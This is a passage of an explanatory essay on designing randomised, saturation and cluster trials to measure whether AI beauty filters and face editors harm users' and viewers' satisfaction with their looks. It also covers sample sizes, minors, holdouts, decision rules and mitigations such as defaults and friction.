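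Pasting the original face back over the edited picture is more reliable, but only if the head has not moved. In some of Ilyosbekov's early tests on faces in profile, the software put a translucent "ghost nose" on the cheek, so he made it skip faces turned too far to the side. The identity score is no longer a fair test of the editor after pasting, because many of the pixels come from the original picture.

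### Separate tests for users and viewers

The developer needs a preregistered randomised trial to find out whether the changes to faces make anyone feel worse. The trial should have separate groups for users and viewers, because the feature may affect them in opposite ways.

Participants in three arms would use the camera themselves, one arm with the beauty feature, another with a playful filter such as a puppy's nose, and the third with no filter. The no-filter arm is necessary because posting an untouched selfie made Mills's participants feel less attractive. The playful filter controls for the fun of trying an effect and makes the study's purpose harder to guess, since participants in both filter arms are testing a filter. It is a poor control on its own because playful filters may do people good, as one survey in *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* tentatively suggests, and a harmless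 beauty filter would then look harmful by comparison.

Participants in three more arms would see a feed of about 20 selfies a day by people their own age. The selfies would be the same in each arm, but shown with the beauty feature, with the playful filter or unedited, as in Kleemans's experiment. Showing each participant a real friend's filtered pictures instead would be too small a dose, since that is one friend in 200, though it may seem more realistic. In the worked example, where viewers lose 3*s*, each viewer would lose 0.015 from a single friend's filter, which even a very large trial could miss.

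A generative editor allows a closer comparison. Two groups of users could request the same new background. One group would receive the editor's full output, and the other would receive the same output with the user's original face pasted back in. Any difference between the groups would come from the unrequested changes to the face.

The trial can measure immediate effects with the 0-to-100 scales that *Impact on women's body satisfaction of exposure to postpartum imagery* used for dissatisfaction with weight and with appearance "right now". It should include separate questions about faces, since the evidence is weakest there. It should also measure benefits such as mood and body appreciation, because the developer cannot judge whether a feature is worth keeping from data on harm alone.

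### Choosing the smallest effect that matters

A trial cannot show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can show that the effect is too small to matter. The developer has to set the threshold for this beforehand. Statisticians call it the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest effect that would change a decision.

Medical researchers often set the smallest effect of interest at the smallest change that patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where patients say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" once their score differs by 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre line. This threshold makes sense for a painkiller but not for aggregate harm, which can consist of changes that nobody notices. If body satisfaction had the same threshold and a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier example of selfies and landscapes, the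 smallest effect of interest would be 0.45 standard deviations. The average effect of idealised images, about 0.3, would then be treated as negligible.

Other researchers base the threshold on an earlier study. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of research on electrical brain stimulation, used the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For Niu's filter experiment, with 75 students in each group, that would be about 0.25 standard deviations. This method can show that an earlier study was too small to support its conclusion, but the threshold depends on how many students Niu recruited, not on how large a harm has to be to matter.

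The closest precedent is a trial of a social media programme to reduce body dissatisfaction among young Indonesian women. Its protocol, *A Novel, Scalable Social Media–Based Intervention (“Warna-Warni Waktu”) to Reduce Body Dissatisfaction*, treats 0.2 standard deviations as the smallest clinically important difference and plans for 900 women in each group. That threshold is reasonable for a programme that takes up women's time and ought to clearly benefit them, but too lenient for a feature that could affect millions of people who never chose it. Where researchers had no comparable data, as in *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, they chose 0.1.

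For a mass-market feature, the developer can set the threshold by working backwards from the number of people affected. A lasting shift of 0.1 standard deviations would put about 187,000 more people in ten million above a cut-off that 10% already exceed. If the developer would accept at most 100,000, the threshold would be 0.055. How many to accept is a value judgement, so a team whose bonus depends on the launch should not make it. A threshold of 0.1 is a workable compromise for lasting effects, and the developer could allow a larger effect for a dip that ends within an hour.

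### How many people the trial needs

The number of people needed in each arm to detect an effect of size *d* is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*. The formula gives about 392 people per arm for a *d* of 0.2 and about 1,570 for a *d* of 0.1, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

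Failing to detect harm does not show that a feature is safe. A non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small to find one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*). To tell these apart, the developer needs an equivalence test (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*), which uses one test to reject a harm of 0.1 standard deviations or more and another to reject a benefit that large. The feature passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between -0.1 and 0.1. A trial needs about 1,710 people per arm to have an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero.

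| People per arm | Chance of detecting a real harm of 0.1 | Chance of ruling out effects of 0.1 if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10% | 0% |
| 392 | 29% | 0% |
| 1,570 | 80% | 75% |
| 1,710 | 83% | 80% |
| 5,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The usual study of filters or idealised images has about 80 people per group, which is too few to be informative about effects of this size, whatever its result. It would miss a real harm of 0.1 nine times out of ten. It also could not rule one out, because its 90% confidence interval is about 0.52 wide and would have to fit between bounds only 0.2 apart. With fewer than about 540 people per group, no result can pass the test. A nonsignificant result from a small study therefore cannot support a company's claim that its filter is harmless.

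A trial with 1,710 people per arm could still be inconclusive. If the measured harm were 0.05, the 90% interval would run from just below zero to 0.106, so the developer could neither confirm the harm nor dismiss it. If the true harm were 0.05, the feature would pass only about 43% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require about 4,950 people per arm.

The feature also has to pass two tests, one for users and one for viewers. A harmless feature with an 80% chance of passing each test has a 64% chance of passing both. With about 2,160 people per arm, those chances rise to 90% and 81%.

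Asking participants how they feel about their looks before the trial reduces these numbers, because the analysis can then adjust for their starting answers. If the earlier and later answers correlate at *r*, the trial needs only 1 − *r*² times as many people. With a correlation of 0.5 over several weeks, 2,160 becomes 1,620 per arm, or 9,720 across six arms. If a fifth of participants drop out, the most that the Indonesian protocol allows for, the developer should start with about 12,150. Most university laboratories could not run a trial that large, but an app with millions of users could easily run one. The Facebook half of the 2020 deactivation study had 19,857 people.

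### Vulnerable people and minors

Li and colleagues warn that an average can hide harm to a subgroup, and that careless subgroup analysis produces unreliable findings. If a developer tests a harmless feature on ten subgroups at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, so the developer should choose one or two subgroups in advance. People already most dissatisfied with their looks are the obvious choice, because Ferguson found that only vulnerable people are affected.

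An ordinary sample contains too few of the most dissatisfied people. In an arm of 1,570, the bottom fifth by satisfaction would be 314 people, enough to detect an effect of about 0.22 but not 0.1. If the developer recruited enough of them to fill half of each arm, there would be 785, enough to detect an effect of 0.14. It would then give each of them less weight in the population average, which would be only about as precise as one from an ordinary sample of 1,150 per arm. The developer should recruit more people to make up for the lost precision.

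Minors are the hardest group to study ethically. Experiments on adults cannot establish how a filter affects a fifteen-year-old, yet it is hard to justify giving her one to test whether it makes her dislike her face. However, releasing the feature without a trial would expose far more teenagers, without asking for consent or measuring the effects.

The developer can reduce the risk by testing adults first, and testing teenagers only if the adult trial rules out effects above the threshold. It could then recruit teenagers who already use similar filters and switch the filters off for a random half, so that the trial would not increase anyone's filter use. An independent ethics board should approve the plan and be able to stop the trial. The trial needs both a parent's permission and the teenager's own agreement, which makes it awkward to hide the purpose behind a cover story. One solution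 is to tell parents the full purpose at the start and the teenagers afterwards.

If the developer excludes people with a history of eating disorders, it protects them during the trial but learns nothing about how the released feature will affect them. It could instead include them only in a switch-off trial, with a clinician following their progress.

### Following people for longer than ten minutes

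To separate a passing dip from a lasting loss, the developer could have people use the feature every day for four weeks and ask them in the morning, before they open the app, how they feel about their looks. A final questionnaire a week after the trial ends would show whether any loss had faded.

Trials of this length are feasible. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on how people interact with AI over time, describes a 21-day randomised trial of a companion chatbot by Guingrich and Graziano and a three-week trial of chatbots that flatter their users. The review also covers simulated users, which would be much cheaper than recruiting 12,150 people. But as Li and colleagues point out, distress in a simulated person does not show that real people would be distressed.

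The developer should compare people by the group it assigned them to, not by how much they used the feature. Li and colleagues describe a four-week chatbot study by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Those people may have been lonelier to begin with.

Four weeks may still be too short. In the earlier example, in which 1% of each session's loss never fades, the lasting loss after four weeks is 0.084, below the threshold of 0.1, so the feature might pass. After a year it would be about 1.1 if nothing slowed it. People would probably adapt or stop using the feature long before then, but the developer should also check whether the loss is still growing at the end of the trial.

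### What these tests miss

The trial gives a rough forecast of what would happen if everyone used the feature. The user arms estimate the private benefit, *b* in the worked example, and the viewer arms estimate part of *c*, the loss from other people's use. If users gain 0.05 and viewers of a fully edited feed lose 0.10, universal use would leave people about 0.05 worse off. Adding an arm in which viewers see a feed with half the selfies edited would help show whether the loss grows in proportion to the share of edited pictures or faster.

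But, like a deactivation trial, it misses harm that reaches a participant through other people. Her classmates have not seen the edited feed, so they don't judge her real face more harshly or pressure her to filter it. She also still sees her usual feed for the rest of the day, which dilutes the effect of 20 selfies. Only a trial that varies the feature across whole friendship groups or schools can measure these effects, and that means releasing it to some of them.

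The results also apply only to the version the developer tested. An update could unintentionally make faces prettier, and repeating a 12,000-person trial for every update would be impractical. The developer could instead repeat the audit, which costs much less, and run another trial only if the new version changed faces more than the tested one did. This works only if the audit's measures predict how people feel, which the developer could check by testing several strengths of the feature in the first trial.

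Li and colleagues want providers to state which users, settings and follow-up periods their evidence covers. For a filter, a provider might honestly state that its evidence covers adults in one country taking 20 selfies a day for four weeks, and shows no effect as large as 0.1 on their satisfaction with their faces. This evidence would not cover a fifteen-year-old at a school where most pupils have the filter.

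## Releasing in stages, monitoring and deciding

Releasing a feature to whole groups can reveal harm that spreads between classmates, which a trial before release misses. It can also reveal harms too rare for a trial to detect. If none of 1,620 people in a trial develops an eating disorder, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 540, because the usual upper limit after zero cases is three divided by the number of people. Among ten million users, that risk would mean about 18,500 cases.

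Companies often release a feature to a random 1% of users, then to 10%, then to everyone. This catches crashes and complaints, but like any trial that randomises individuals, it misses a loss that users and non-users share.

### Varying how many people have the filter

In a saturation design, the developer first randomly assigns whole groups to different saturations, then randomly chooses who in each group gets the feature. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) credits the design to a 2008 paper by Hudgens and Halloran, who proposed it as a compromise between randomising individuals and randomising whole groups. Suppose a developer gives a filter to 10% of students at some colleges, 50% at others and 90% at the rest. In the worked example, where a user gains 1 and everyone loses 3*s*, the results would be:

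| Share with the filter | Non-users | Users | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | -0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | -0.2 |
| 50% | -1.5 | -0.5 | 1 | -1 |
| 90% | -2.7 | -1.7 | 1 | -1.8 |

An ordinary trial would find only the gap of 1. The non-users' results reveal the cost that it hides:

$$\frac{-2.7 - (-0.3)}{0.9 - 0.1} = -3$$

In *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017) call an effect diversionary when a treatment benefits its recipients at the expense of others in their group. At the 10% colleges, users are 0.7 better off than if the filter did not exist, but the average student is 0.2 worse off.

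The 50% level shows whether the loss grows in proportion to use. If the loss were 3*s*², non-users would be at -0.03, -0.75 and -2.43 with 10%, 50% and 90% use, so they would lose more than twice as much between 50% and 90% as between 10% and 50%. A developer who measured only 10% and 90% would wrongly assume a straight line between them.

The developer can raise saturation gradually, for example by starting all the colleges at 10% for a month. A random two-thirds would then move to 50%, and half of those would later move to 90%. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) notes that running such designs in sequence lets researchers see how spillovers change over time. For teenagers, the developer could run the design in reverse by switching off an existing filter for different shares of pupils.

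### Choosing the groups

Colleges and schools have clear boundaries, but students also see pictures from friends elsewhere. Students surveyed by Bursztyn and colleagues thought that about 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram attended the same college. If the other 40% of a student's friends use the filter at the average rate of 50%, the share of all her friends who use it is 26% at a college assigned to 10% and 74% at one assigned to 90%. Non-users would then be at -0.78 and -2.22, and the estimated harm would be 1.8 instead of 3.

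This error can reverse the launch decision. If the true *c* were 1.5, the developer would estimate 0.9, conclude that users' gain of 1 outweighs it, and launch a filter that leaves everyone at -0.5. The developer can reduce the error by measuring what share of each student's feed comes from outside the college.

A platform can also build groups from its own records. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with hundreds of millions of users, does this with a method it developed to test features that encourage sharing. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the software, which links users who follow, message or share with each other, then divides them into clusters with few links between them. It recommends capping each cluster at 0.1% to 1% of users. A company could use the same clusters to study how people feel about their looks.

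A trial's saturation also depends on how many people use the filter. If a developer offers it to 90% of a college but only 35% of those students use it, the true saturation is about 32%, and the trial would provide no direct evidence about a world in which nearly everyone filters.

### How many people and groups

A group trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many people as one that randomises individuals, which came to about eleven times in the earlier example of 500 pupils per school. Questioning only 50 people per group, with the same within-group correlation *ρ* of 0.02, lowers the multiplier:

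$$1 + 49 \times 0.02 = 1.98$$

The trial therefore needs about twice as many people. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between non-users at the 10% and 90% colleges, the developer would need about 3,100 non-users at each level. With 50 non-users per college, that means 62 colleges per level, or 186 for all three levels. If *ρ* were 0.05, the trial would need 108 colleges per level, so the developer should estimate *ρ* from a pilot survey before deciding how many colleges to include.

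The levels also affect precision. Baird and colleagues show that the best pair for measuring the slope is symmetric around 50%. For groups of 500 with a *ρ* of 0.02, where researchers question everyone, their formula gives about 11% and 89%. They also offer free software for planning such trials. In a World Bank blog post, one of the team warns that an equal split between treated, untreated and separate control groups is not usually best, though it looks natural.

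If each of the 186 colleges has 500 students, about 46,500 people would receive the filter. Releasing it to a random 10% of an app with 100 million users would expose 10 million people without revealing *c*. Concentrating the release in a few places exposes far fewer people and gives more information, although people at the 90% colleges bear more of the risk.

### Trials to copy

The best model for a staged release is a French trial of intensive job counselling for unemployed graduates, which economists ran between 2007 and 2010. They offered the counselling to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers, depending on the community. The trial covered 235 communities and nearly 30,000 people, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised evaluations of social programmes.

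After eight months, people offered job counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people in the same communities who were not. But those without the offer were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in communities with no counselling, so most of the apparent gain came from their loss. A trial that compared people only within the same communities and ended after eight months would have made the programme look successful. In very competitive job markets, the people without the offer were 7.7 points behind. The gains disappeared after 12 months, and Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* that the programme had very little net benefit.

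Schools can host trials of this kind too. *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (2026) describes an anti-bullying experiment for which researchers randomly chose 28 of 56 schools, mapped friendships by asking students whom they spent time with, and identified the best-connected students. They then invited a random half of those students to regular meetings. Popularity matters for filters too, because a few popular people may account for most of the pictures that others see. A developer that measures saturation by counting accounts might record 10% at a school where half of the selfies in pupils' feeds are filtered, so it should measure the share of pictures seen that are filtered.

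*Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design* (2026) reports a simulation based on the same experiment, using data on 1,214 students with 11 friends each on average. In the simulation, assigning clusters of friends together gave steadier estimates of the effect of treating everyone than assigning students one by one.

The closest trial under way is in Bradford, England. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), an entry in a public register of trials, describes a plan to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 schools. Researchers will randomly assign whole year groups to an app that limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it overnight, or one that only records use. The main outcome is anxiety after six weeks, but the questionnaires also cover body image, according to Born in Bradford, the research programme that hosts the trial.

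With 30 to 36 year groups and a *ρ* of 0.02, a trial of that size could detect an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations, somewhat more than the 0.1 that would matter for a mass-market filter. Each year group either gets the intervention as a whole or doesn't, so the trial can't measure how a loss grows with saturation. But it shows that schools and an ethics committee will accept random assignment of whole friendship groups.

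### Keeping some groups without it

A holdout is a randomly chosen set of users or groups that a developer keeps without a feature to measure its long-run effect. If 0.1% of each day's loss never faded, instead of the 1% in the earlier example, the lasting loss after four weeks would be 0.008 standard deviations, too small for any feasible trial to detect, but after a year it would be 0.11. Holding out individuals would again miss the effect of their friends' use, so the developer has to keep some colleges without the filter for a year or more and survey new students as they arrive.

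A recent scandal shows how a holdout can go wrong. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but kept the change from about 10% of its US users, some 15 million. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that the company wanted to know whether the change reduced the time people spent on the platform. A 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 was in the group that did not get the change. An internal review found that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design", according to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026). TikTok denies that such tests make the platform less safe for the users in them.

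The holdout group was far larger than most purposes require. Detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations takes about 157,000 people per arm, and TikTok held out nearly a hundred times as many. The internal review recommended shrinking the group to below 1%, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

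More importantly, TikTok withheld a protection rather than a feature. Users without a safeguard face a risk that the company already thought worth reducing, whereas students at a college without a new beauty filter only miss some fun. But a filter trial can also end up withholding a protection. Once it shows that the filter does harm, the developer should stop using the 90% colleges for measurement and start reducing saturation there.

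A developer must also not offer fake protections. New York alleges in a lawsuit that TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, versions of safety tools that did not work (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). A "turn off beautification" switch that did nothing would give a scientifically useful comparison, but it would deceive people who had asked for protection.

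### What to watch

A developer's usage figures omit non-users, who might be hurt by other people's use of a feature. *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks* (2025) shows how to include them. It compares people who did not receive an education programme in villages where many others did with people in villages where nobody did. A developer could similarly ask non-users at the 90% colleges how satisfied they are with their faces, whether they feel pressure to filter, and whether they would prefer that nobody had the filter.

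It could also count how often non-users still post selfies, which costs nothing and doesn't depend on what people are willing to admit. But a student who posts fewer selfies may feel ashamed of her face or relieved to have stopped competing, so the count cannot replace the questions.

The developer should track the share of people with serious dissatisfaction as well as the average. Either measure may reveal harm first, depending on how the harm is distributed among users. If everyone's dissatisfaction rises by 0.1 standard deviations, a trial that randomises individuals needs about 1,570 people per arm to detect the change in the average, but about 4,400 to detect the rise in the share above a clinical cut-off. If the same average rise comes entirely from the most dissatisfied fifth, as in the earlier example, about 200 people per arm are enough to detect the rise in the share above the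 cut-off.

### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

A team that sees the results first can always find a reason to continue. Before the release, the developer should therefore publish what it will do in each case. One possible set of rules compares non-users at high saturation with non-users at low saturation, using a threshold of 0.1 standard deviations for a lasting loss:

| Result | Action |
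|---|---|
| The whole confidence interval is below a loss of 0.1 | Extend the release to more groups |
| The interval includes 0.1 | Keep saturation where it is and collect more data |
| The whole interval is above 0.1 | Reduce saturation and redesign the filter |
| The share above the clinical cut-off clearly rises by more than 2 points | Reduce saturation, whatever the average |

The last threshold is close to what a uniform shift of 0.1 would cause, so it mostly detects harm that falls on a minority of people. Someone outside the product team should choose both this threshold and the 0.1.

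The second row, an inconclusive result, matters most because many trials end that way. Zuckerberg wanted quite clear evidence of harm before restricting filters, so under his rule an inconclusive result leads to a full release, whereas under the rules above the developer pauses the release. Pausing is better when the developer can finish the trial in a few months, since a short delay does users little harm and a standard of beauty may not fall back once it has risen. But if the developer never collects enough data for a clear answer, a useful feature could be held back indefinitely. The plan should therefore set an end date and a sample size large enough to give a clear answer.

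The release plan should also set how many times the team will check the results. If a team applies the usual 5% significance test ten times as results come in, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm from a harmless filter. Standard methods correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check, but the developer has to choose the number of checks beforehand.

### Ways to reduce the harm

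If the results call for action, the developer can do much short of removing the filter:

| Lever | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Off by default | Nobody filters without choosing to | Does little for people who filter only to keep up |
| Cap on strength | Each picture changes less | Viewers may find subtle edits harder to dismiss |
| Friction, such as an extra tap every time | People who care least stop | Annoys people who value the filter |
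| Varied output | Faces converge less | Viewers still see better-looking faces |
| Age limit | Fewer teenagers filter | Requires age checks, and teenagers still see adults' pictures |

Turning the filter off by default is usually the best place to start. If 80% of people use the filter when it is on by default and 30% use it when they have to turn it on, the average in the worked example improves from -1.6 to -0.6.

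Capping a filter's strength could make universal use more harmful. Halving the strength might halve both the user's benefit and everyone's loss, which would leave each person at -1 instead of -2. But if viewers compare themselves just as much with a subtly edited face, the benefit would halve while the loss stayed the same, leaving everyone at -2.5. The developer should therefore test the capped version in the viewer arms of the trial before relying on it.

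Capping the change to each face would be better than capping the filter's overall strength. With a one-millimetre limit, the filter in the nose example would take one millimetre off a 42-millimetre nose instead of five, and would pull unusual faces towards the template much less.

Friction deters the people who value the filter least. Suppose the benefit of filtering varies evenly between 0 and 2 across users, and an extra step reduces that benefit by 0.5 each time. The quarter of people who value the filter least would stop using it. If *c* is 3, average welfare rises from -2 to about -1.7. If *c* is 0.5, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.2, because the nuisance to users outweighs the small gain to viewers. In this example, friction helps only when *c* is above 1.75, so a developer that has not measured *c* can't know whether friction would help overall.

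Varying the filters' output addresses only homogenisation. The girl with the 38-millimetre nose would look less unusual beside the edited faces, but no more attractive.

### When someone asks to look better

Refusing individual requests is a worse tool than any of these. It takes the filter away from people who value it greatly, as Caroline Rocha once did, as readily as from people who would hardly miss it, whereas friction and defaults mostly affect the second group. A girl who is refused can also switch to another app within a minute, and the refusal might make her think that something about her face is a sensitive matter.

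A model also cannot tell from one request how many of the girl's friends filter their pictures. If the evidence from groups justified a ban, the developer should impose it openly on everyone, because refusals based on a model's guesses would be inconsistent. Someone who asked for "a fresher look" might get the same edit that was refused to someone who asked for a smaller nose.

The way a model interprets a vague request works as a default for millions of people. "Make me look better" may mean better light, a straighter horizon or no food on the teeth. In the poll that PetaPixel reported, the most common edit was to light and tone. A sensible first response is therefore to improve the photograph without changing the shape of the face or the skin tone, then tell the user what has changed and ask whether she wants anything else.

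If an adult then asks for a narrower nose, the editor should make only that change, without suggesting other flaws or narrowing her nose again when she next asks for a new background. Asking what she has in mind also produces more variety than applying the model's default version of a good face. With a teenager, the editor has more reason to stop at the photographic changes, and if her messages suggest distress about her looks, it should respond to that before editing the picture.

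A developer can test for this by adding vague requests to the audit. If "make me look better" narrows noses on most of the 360 portraits, the model is applying a beauty standard that the request did not specify.

### Choice, taste and other apps

The most serious objection is that people enjoy filters and have a right to alter their own pictures. Zuckerberg called the proposed ban paternalistic, which is accurate for a rule that stops a woman from using a filter for her own good, but less accurate for one meant to protect the people who see her pictures. Defaults and friction also leave the choice with the user, and a girl who filters only because her friends do might welcome a rule, as the hockey players did. Still, enjoyment should count fully in the calculation. If the saturation trial found that *c* was well below *b*, the developer should leave willing users alone and look after the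 minority who do not filter.

Critics may also object to a company deciding what beauty is, although a company already does so when it releases a filter with a 32-millimetre nose. The levers differ in how much further judgement they require. Leaving a filter off by default requires none, and a limit of one millimetre applies equally to narrowing and widening. Varied templates are harder to do fairly because someone has to choose them, and the attractiveness ratings in an audit depend on who the raters are. Developers therefore have good reason to prefer the simpler levers and to publish how they recruited their raters.

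Users may also move to other apps. Viewers are affected by the total share of edited pictures, whichever app people used, so the developer should ask participants about their editing in every app. Suppose 80% of people filter their pictures, and a change to the app would halve that share if nobody switched apps. If half of those who would stop switch to another app and filter there instead, the share falls only to 60%, and the average improves from -1.6 to -1.2 instead of -0.8. Banning the filter probably drives more people away than turning it off by default, since a default lets users who want the filter turn it back on.

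Companies can avoid part of this problem by acting together. Meta's settlement does this with time limits. According to the California Attorney General, they will fall from two hours a day to one if other platforms accept similar terms. A similar clause on automatic beautification would remove the advantage of being the last app to offer it.

### Companies that bury bad results

A company that runs these trials may not like the results. Meta stopped Project Mercury after early results suggested harm, though it says the method was flawed. Since then, companies have had even less incentive to measure harm, because their findings can be used against them in court. EPIC, a US privacy group, notes that the states' claims against Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and communications, which the states obtained through the courts.

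Registering a trial in advance is the easier remedy. The Bradford researchers registered their main outcome (anxiety), sample size and plan for sharing data in July 2026, two months before enrolment was due to begin. If they replace anxiety with whichever measure improved, or publish no results, others will be able to tell. A filter developer could register its saturation levels and decision rules in the same way. But registration is of little use if the company chooses which trials to register, because it could run private pilots and register only the filters that passed.

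Outside auditors can close that gap if they can compare the company's internal list of experiments with the public register. They can also measure what a filter does to faces without the company's help, since generating the pictures takes few resources. A saturation trial requires the company's cooperation, because only the company can control who has the feature. Independent researchers would need to hold the trial's assignment list and raw data, under a contract that lets them publish without the company's approval.

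Access to company data can also compromise independence. Meta employees helped write the largest deactivation study, although the team still published results slightly unfavourable to the company. Auditors who depend on a company for future data may hesitate to embarrass it, so a regulator should appoint them or at least be able to replace them.

Neither remedy works against a company that runs no trials. A regulator could require a registered saturation trial before any feature that alters faces by default reaches more than, say, a million people. It could also reduce penalties for companies that promptly publish findings of harm and act on them, so that they would be better off publishing than waiting for a court to discover the harm.
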